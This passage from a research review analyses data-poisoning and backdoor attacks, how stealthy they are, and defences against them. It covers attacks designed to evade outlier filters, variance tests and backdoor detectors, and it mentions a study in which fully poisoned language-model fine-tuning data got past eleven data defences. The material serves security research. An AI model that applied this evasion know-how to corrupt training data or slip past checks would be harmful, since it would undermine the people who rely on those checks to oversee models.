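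The repair could lower the learner's accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. With trusted images equal to 1% of the training set, it cut the success rate of all six attacks on CIFAR-10 to 4% or less. On ImageNet, three of the six still succeeded 20% to 48% of the time after this repair, but with 2.5% trusted images none succeeded more than 5% of the time. One attack on ImageNet was almost undetectable, at 0.55, and had a success rate of 46%. Repair with 1% trusted images reduced this to 7%.

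Over-poisoning made backdoors harder to remove, although the difference on CIFAR-10 was small. Removing a backdoor made with 10 images lowered accuracy by about 1 point, compared with nearly 2 points for one made with 2,000. Model size had a larger effect. With CLIP, a large model trained on images and text, full repair sometimes lowered accuracy by 8 points, but the detector reliably identified the poisoned models.

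None of the data poisoning attacks tested was both hard to detect and hard to remove. One attack designed to resist the repair still worked at least 35% of the time afterwards, but it was easy to detect. An attacker who controlled the training process did much better, with a backdoor that worked at least 75% of the time after repair and had a detectability of at most 0.66.

The evidence has some gaps. To save computing time, Lukas and Kerschbaum poisoned the ImageNet and CLIP models by fine-tuning clean ones, and each success rate after repair comes from a single run. Their results also depend on the learner having trusted images. For ImageNet, someone has to check about 30,000 images, or 2.5% of the training set.

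### Many small changes in regression

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, argue that attackers should often prefer many small changes to a few large ones. Their example is training data from sensors. Factories tend to buy sensors from a few suppliers, so many devices share the same weaknesses, and an attacker who can compromise one can compromise others with little extra effort.

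This is sound advice against a learner who looks for outliers, but a random audit is more likely to detect the attack as the attacker corrupts more records. Auditing is harder in the sensor example, because an attacker who controls the devices also controls the source that the auditor would check the records against.

In their formulation, the attacker maximises

α × damage − (1 − α) × detection risk,

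after rescaling damage and risk so that neither dominates. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at α = 0.1 mostly about stealth. This resembles the expected-damage formula, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. But their detection risk is a score based on how the poisoned records sit around a model fitted to clean data, not the probability that a particular test raises an alarm. The results therefore show how attacks fare as α changes, without identifying the best α for the attacker.

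The experiments used four data sets, on loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, with up to 45% of the training records poisoned. As expected, stealthier attacks did less damage to an undefended model, but they also got past the defences. These included TRIM, the trimmed regression of Jagielski and colleagues, and SEVER, a filter from Diakonikolas and colleagues for records with an unusual influence on the model.

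When the attacker cared mostly about stealth, most of the defences made the model's predictions worse. Even when the attacker cared only about damage, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the records were poisoned.

These defences may have failed because the poisoned records were too well hidden or because they discarded too many genuine ones, and the experiments don't separate the two causes. Several defences need to know in advance how many records to reject, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set them to reject 40% whatever the true poisoned fraction. When that fraction was low, most of the rejected records must have been genuine. A stealthy attack also does little damage, so there was less to gain from removing it.

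In an artificial example, TRIM failed once poisoned records made up more than about 24% of the data, even though it was given the correct number of them. By then the poison had probably pulled the fitted line so far that the genuine records had larger errors than the poisoned ones.

Their own defence, BayesClean, works without trusted data or knowledge of the poisoned fraction. It fits a Bayesian regression to all the records, which gives each one a predicted outcome and a standard deviation for that prediction. It accepts records close to the prediction, flags those further away for inspection, and rejects the most distant ones. Poisoned records that are inconsistent with the clean data increase the standard deviations, so the band of accepted records widens as the poisoned fraction grows.

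BayesClean beat most of the other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the records were poisoned, including against stealthy attacks. DUTI, a defence that uses a small set of trusted records, also did well, except on the house price dataset, where it had only eight trusted records.

BayesClean is very strict in these experiments. It accepts records up to half a standard deviation from the prediction, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also rejected the ones marked for inspection. If the errors follow a bell curve and the band is symmetric, this discards about 62% of clean records. The true share may differ, because the condition printed in the paper compares absolute values and doesn't give a quite symmetric band. A straight line fitted to thousands of records can stay accurate after such a loss, but a more flexible model might not. The attacks were also designed against an undefended model,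 and an attacker who knew about BayesClean might do better, as Koh and colleagues did when they designed attacks for specific outlier checks.

### The cost of strict checks

A stricter check leaves less room for poison but removes more good data. It can also hide the change the learner is trying to measure. Suppose the factory's true average has risen to 0.05 since last year, and the learner discards readings too far from last year's average of 0:

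| Largest distance allowed | Good readings lost | Shift from adding 100 readings at the limit to a batch centred on 0 | Average reported when the true average is 0.05 and there is no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | about 30 | 0.03 | 0.049 |
| 2 | about 460 | 0.02 | 0.039 |
| 1 | about 3,200 | 0.014 | 0.015 |

Tightening the limit from 3 to 1 halves the damage the attacker can do. But the learner then misses 70% of the real change even without an attack, because the filter removes more of the high readings than the low ones. Frederickson and colleagues similarly warn that a detector sensitive to outliers will also reject ordinary drift in the data.

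*Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019) models filtering as a game between a learner and an attacker. The learner loses from the poisoned records that pass the filter and from the good records it removes. Ou and Samavi show that no fixed filter strength is likely to be stable. The attacker places poison just inside the limit, and the learner responds by tightening the filter slightly. Eventually the filter does more harm by removing good records than it prevents by removing poison, so the learner has a reason to relax it.

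Their solution is to choose the filter strength at random. The learner sets the probabilities so that a poisoned record's expected damage, which is again its damage multiplied by its chance of passing the filter, is the same at every limit in use. The attacker then has no reason to prefer one of these limits over another when placing the poison.

Ou and Samavi tested this on 4,601 e-mails, assuming the attacker could manipulate 20% of the training data. One solution used two filter strengths, removing either 5.8% or 15.7% of the records with roughly equal probability. A poisoned record at the weaker filter's limit passes only about half the time, so to be as useful to the attacker, it must do about twice as much damage as one at the stronger filter's limit, which always passes. Accuracy under the best attack was 85.6% with these two strengths and 86.1% with three. Filtering also lowered accuracy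 when there was no attack.

A check that rejects whole data sets will sometimes reject clean ones, and when corruption is rare, most of its alarms are false. Suppose 1 batch in 100 is corrupt, and a check catches 90% of corrupt batches with a 5% false alarm rate. Out of 10,000 batches, it flags 90 corrupt ones and 495 clean ones, so only 15% of the alarms are correct. If the learner discards every flagged batch, the check is worthwhile only if using a corrupt batch does at least 5.5 times as much harm as discarding a clean one. If only 1 batch in 1,000 is corrupt, the ratio rises to about 55.

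A check that deters attacks can also leave the learner with no reason to keep using it. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) analyses this problem for vehicles that train a shared model together. Defending is worthwhile only if it costs no more than the damage it prevents, so a learner who expects no attack does better without a defence. But if the learner stops defending, attacking may become worthwhile again. For some costs, the only stable outcome is therefore for the learner to choose at random whether to defend and for the attacker to choose at random whether to attack.

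The learner can reduce the harm from false alarms by investigating before discarding anything. If the factory's variance test raises an alarm, the learner could first remeasure the parts with readings above 3. With 50 changes of 4, about 42 of the roughly 55 readings in that range would be corrupt, so the learner would find the problem almost immediately. A clean batch would have only 13 or 14 such readings, all genuine, and the learner could keep the data after a few measurements. With 400 changes of 0.5, hardly any of the corrupt readings would be above 3, so the learner would still have to remeasure parts at random.

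## Does a small budget make corruption undetectable?

Researchers who justify a budget on grounds of stealth usually argue that a learner detects corruption because the data differ from clean data, and that the norms of the corruption vector measure how much they differ. By this reasoning, an attack with a small budget goes undetected and one with a large budget gets detected.

The first premise is mostly right, although it leaves out random audits and assumes that the learner knows what clean data look like. The second premise is weaker because the corruption vector compares each record with its original, which the learner never sees. The learner can only compare the data with an expectation, such as a bell curve, a physical law or last year's records, and the two comparisons can give very different results.

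### Small changes that stand out

Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, studies data from systems that change over time. An engineer records the state of a system and the control signals sent to it, then fits a model that predicts each state from the previous one. In a heated room, for example, the next temperature might be

0.7 × current temperature + 0.5 × heater setting + noise,

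with temperatures and settings measured from their averages. The engineer doesn't know the numbers 0.7 and 0.5, and estimates them by least squares.

Suppose the heater settings have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The temperature then has a standard deviation of about 0.71. If an attacker adds a random error with a tenth of that standard deviation to every recorded temperature, the spread of the recorded temperatures rises by only 0.5%, which nobody would notice.

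The attack is easier to detect in the model's residuals. In clean data they contain only the noise, so their variance is 0.01. An error in one temperature affects two residuals, because that temperature is the outcome of one step and the starting point of the next. The attack raises the variance to about 0.0176, an increase of 76%. With 200 readings, the standard error of this variance is about 10%, so a variance test would almost certainly detect the attack. The residuals help because the model accounts for the heater, which causes most of the ordinary variation in temperature. The errors are small compared with that ordinary variation, but not compared with the noise that remains.

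The correlation between neighbouring residuals is a second indicator. If one recorded temperature is too high, the room seems to warm too much in one step and cool too much in the next, so neighbouring residuals tend to have opposite signs. In this example their correlation is about −0.2, nearly three standard errors from zero. Unlike the variance test, the correlation test doesn't require the engineer to know the noise level, but it does assume that the noise at one step is unrelated to the noise at the next.

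Russo tested the variance indicator on a system with four linked variables and 200 time steps. The attacker made the residuals as large as possible, as a rough proxy for maximising damage, while limiting the size of the changes relative to the data. The test easily detected the attack even when the limit was small. These conditions favoured the test, since the attacker was maximising almost exactly what it measures. But Russo also proves that an attack chosen independently of the noise can't reduce the expected size of the residuals, so the test may also detect attackers who aren't trying to maximise them.

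### Large changes that pass

An attacker who knows about these tests can design the attack around them. In Russo's next experiment, the attacker maximised the error in the engineer's estimates while limiting changes to the size of the residuals and to their correlations over 25 time lags. The data covered 500 time steps, and the attacker could alter all 2,504 recorded numbers. With every limit set at 5%, the estimated effect of each state on the next was off by about 2, measured as a matrix norm. The corresponding number in the heated room is only 0.7. The residuals and their correlations looked normal, and a check for outliers found no difference at any limit Russo tried.

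Russo concludes that an attack doesn't have to be sparse to be stealthy. The experiment shows this only for the tests the attacker had planned for, and planning for them required the complete clean data.

Another of Russo's attacks does not limit the size of the changes. It replaces the whole record of heater settings with fresh random numbers from the same distribution. Every setting changes, usually by more than a typical setting's distance from the average, but no test of the settings alone can detect the attack because their distribution stays the same. The false settings are unrelated to the temperatures, so the engineer's estimate of the heater's effect shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows.

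The engineer can detect this attack by testing whether the heater settings help predict the temperature. In Russo's example with 1,000 readings, the test statistic was about 233 for clean data and 0.15 for poisoned data. A low value is suspicious only because the engineer knows that heaters heat rooms. Someone studying whether a new drug works couldn't treat a missing effect as evidence of tampering.

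Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, develop the same idea for generative models, which learn to produce new images or text resembling their training data. Their attack changes how often two features occur together while leaving the frequency of each one intact. Suppose a set of 10,000 medical records contains equal numbers of women and men, and half of each group has a certain diagnosis. The attacker adds the diagnosis to 1,000 women's records and removes it from 1,000 men's:

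| | Diagnosis | No diagnosis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 2,500 → 3,500 | 2,500 → 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Men | 2,500 → 1,500 | 2,500 → 3,500 | 5,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The attacker has altered 20% of the records, raising the correlation between sex and diagnosis from 0 to 0.4 without changing any of the totals.

Mohus and colleagues grade attacks by how much information about the clean data a simple detector would need to catch them. A level-0 attack changes the number of records, so the detector needs only the grand total. A level-1 attack changes how common a single feature is, so the detector needs the row and column totals. The attack in the table is level 2, so the detector needs the four numbers inside the table. With M features, a level-1 detector must store about M numbers and a level-2 detector about M².

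These levels measure the detector's workload, which is manageable at level 2. A data set with 40 labelled features has 780 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly. If the features were unrelated in clean data, a learner with 10,000 records could test every pair with an overall false alarm rate of 5% and still detect any correlation well above 0.04. But real features are often related, which is a harder problem. Mohus and colleagues suggest flagging the pairs with the most extreme associations, but concede that some genuine associations may be stronger than the attacker's. An attacker can also choose features that nobody has labelled.

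In the largest example, the attacker replaced 70,170 of 121,599 photographs of faces, or 58% of the training set, to link being male with having high cheekbones. Training on the poisoned set instead of the clean one raised the correlation between the two features from −0.14 to 0.44 in faces produced by one image generator, and from −0.06 to 0.16 in faces produced by a second kind of generator.

The evidence that the attack was stealthy is less convincing. Mohus and colleagues trained ten clean and ten poisoned generators for each comparison and found no significant difference in how often high cheekbones appeared. But across the 20 generators in one comparison, the frequency ranged from 6% to 51%, so the test could have missed a large change.

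The replacement photographs were genuine, so a check for altered images would not catch them, but they came from a held-out fifth of the collection. That fifth contains about 5,300 photographs of men with high cheekbones, and the attack requires 35,085. It would have to use each photograph nearly seven times, and exact duplicates are easy to find. Mohus and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who avoids duplicates can replace far fewer images. In a separate experiment with a different pair of features, the effect became statistically significant once the attacker controlled more than 10% of the data.

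In a more extreme case, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) reports that language-model fine-tuning data made up entirely of poisoned examples got past 11 defences applied to the data, although audits of the trained models sometimes detected a problem.

### Stealth in text

Text has no natural measure of distance, so papers on textual attacks use several substitutes. The 2019 survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* points out that the norms used for images can't be applied directly to text. A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, so a cap on the size of each change has no obvious meaning.

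Small changes are also easier to see in text than in images. *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023) observes that people rarely notice altered pixels but easily notice a changed character or swapped word. According to *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), a norm limit is a reasonable stand-in for what people can see in images. For text, researchers have counted changed words or measured the distance between numerical representations of whole sentences, which is meant to reflect how much the meaning changed.

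Other papers measure stealth without comparing the text to an original. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) measures the share of a text's length that the trigger takes up. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) counts grammatical errors and measures the text's perplexity, or unpredictability.

An attack that changes fewer words can produce less natural text. Inserting one odd word into a 200-word review changes 0.5% of it, while having a language model rewrite the review may change almost every word. But *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* finds that inserted triggers raise perplexity and grammatical errors above the level of clean text, while rewritten texts read more like ordinary human writing. A learner who screens for awkward language is therefore more likely to catch the insertion.

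### Backdoors and natural features

The learner may not know what clean data look like, which is normal for photographs. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature.

In one experiment, researchers pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels correct. The trained model became more likely to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. Some real cats wear hats, so it isn't clear that a detector should flag such pictures. An attacker can also use a feature already in the training data as a trigger, in which case the corruption vector is zero by every norm. For example, adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make models trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures classify it as a tennis ball. Earlier research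 found that deer antlers have a similar effect on models trained on CIFAR-10.

Every defence must therefore rely on some assumption, which an attacker can try to violate. For example, some defences assume that the trigger is small, so an attacker can use a large but natural-looking one, like a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones, which may be false if the poisoned examples are correctly labelled.

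Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set gains one more such example. To measure this for a simple backdoor, they poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, so that the number of poisoned examples varied between models. Their practical method approximates this calculation, then removes the examples that seem to contain the strongest feature. It worked against a range of standard attacks.

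Clean data also have a strongest feature, which this method could remove by mistake. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a natural feature stronger than the attacker's trigger would itself make a more effective trigger, so a defence has no reason to prefer removing the attacker's. This is a good answer if the goal is a model that is hard to manipulate, but it doesn't help a learner who wants to know whether somebody has tampered with the data.

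Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a related result for a learner who has the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly, but doesn't know the attack. They allow only attacks whose backdoored records come from a very different distribution, which should make detection easier. Still, if the number of possible records is infinite, then for every detector there is some combination of clean distribution and attack against which it does no better than guessing.

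Suppose there are a million possible records, all equally likely in clean data, and the attacker replaces the whole training set with draws from a secret list of 10,000. The total variation distance between the clean and poisoned distributions is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. But each record on the list is ordinary, and the learner doesn't have the list, so it can detect the attack only by noticing that records repeat more often than they would in clean data.

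Pichler and colleagues derive a formula which implies that a detector needs at least about 150 records to keep its average error rate down to 5% against every attack this different from clean data. If the records are black-and-white images with 784 pixels, the minimum is more than 10^117.

Real attackers don't choose from every imaginable distribution, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can work in specific cases. Such detection relies on assumptions about the attacker, whether stated or not. Pichler and colleagues also found that almost all the published defences were tested only on models with backdoors, with no report of how often the defences flag clean models.

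### Limiting detectability directly

If norms are an unreliable guide to detection, a researcher could instead limit how much the attack changes the distribution of the data, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Ye, Esnaola and colleagues (2022), in *Stealth Data Injection Attacks with Sparsity Constraints*, do this for electricity grids. Sensors measure the flow of power around the grid, and the operator uses the measurements to estimate its state. The attacker adds random errors to the measurements, designed to minimise

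information the measurements give about the grid + λ × divergence from clean measurements.

The first term, the mutual information between the grid's state and the measurements, falls as the attack becomes more disruptive. The second term limits detection, and a larger λ makes the attacker more cautious. Because the first term doesn't depend on a particular estimation method, the attack should harm any method that uses the measurements.

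With no limit on how many sensors the attacker can alter, the best attack by this standard alters all of them. Ye and colleagues add a count budget because breaking into every sensor is unrealistic. Their model therefore uses sparsity to represent limited access and the divergence to account for stealth.

They compare errors that are independent at each sensor with errors that the attacker coordinates. For the same number of sensors, coordinated errors leave the operator with less information and are also less likely to be detected. A simplified example shows why. Suppose two sensors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, because they respond to much the same thing. The attacker adds an error with a variance of 0.2 to each:

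| Errors added | Divergence | Variance added to the sensors' average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Identical at both sensors | 0.01 | 0.2 |

Both attacks alter two sensors by the same typical amount, but their divergences differ by a factor of almost 50. Independent errors make the sensors disagree, which rarely happens in clean data, whereas identical errors keep them in agreement and distort their average more.

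The number of altered sensors still matters. *Information Theoretic Data Injection Attacks with Sparsity Constraints* (Ye, Esnaola and colleagues, 2020) simulated an attacker adding independent errors to one sensor after another in a grid. The probability of detection rose abruptly once the attacker had compromised a critical number of sensors. That number was the same for a cautious attacker (λ = 30) and a bolder one (λ = 2), which suggests that it depends on the layout of the grid.

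The detection probabilities in both studies come from a test that raises an alarm when the measurements are at least twice as probable under attack as without one. Its false alarm rate is therefore at most half its detection rate. If it detects an attack 1% of the time, its false alarm rate is 0.5% or less. A test with the more usual false alarm rate of 5% would detect the same attack more often.

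A serious weakness of a divergence budget is that someone has to know the distribution of clean data to calculate it. Ye and colleagues assume that the grid's state and the sensor noise both follow normal distributions with known variances and correlations. That may be reasonable for an electricity grid, which obeys known physical laws and produces a constant stream of measurements. But Khaddaj and colleagues note that there is almost no formal description of the distribution of photographs. An attacker with a wrong model of the clean data could design an attack that has a small calculated divergence but is easy to see in practice.

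A small divergence rules out any reliable test of the data, but a large one doesn't guarantee detection, as the secret list of records showed, because the best test requires knowing what the attacker did. A random audit can still catch an attacker when the divergence is small.

### What norm budgets are still good for

Norm budgets require no model of the clean data. A researcher can say that an attack used 250 documents, or changed no pixel by more than 8 out of 255, without knowing how documents or pictures are distributed. Other researchers can then test their own attacks and defences at the same budget. The comparison is imperfect, since papers count replacements differently and use different units. Divergences would be harder to compare, because their values depend on each paper's model of the clean data.

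A count budget also corresponds to quantities a learner can control or measure, such as how many records an outsider can write to and how likely a random audit is to find a corrupted record.

Certificates need norm budgets too. Deep Partition Aggregation, for example, relies on each added or deleted record changing at most one vote. A limit on divergence wouldn't cap the number of records changed. Raising all 10,000 factory readings by 0.01 produces a divergence of only 0.5, but it changes every record and could therefore affect every vote.

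A certificate covers every attack within its count budget, including those that nobody could detect, so it holds whether or not a small budget makes an attack stealthy. Khaddaj and colleagues trace its drawback to the assumption that, on clean data, a model can perform well using only features that appear in more examples than the attacker can corrupt. Many useful features are rarer than that. If adding or deleting any 250 records can't change a diagnosis, then adding 250 genuine records of a rare disease can't change it either.
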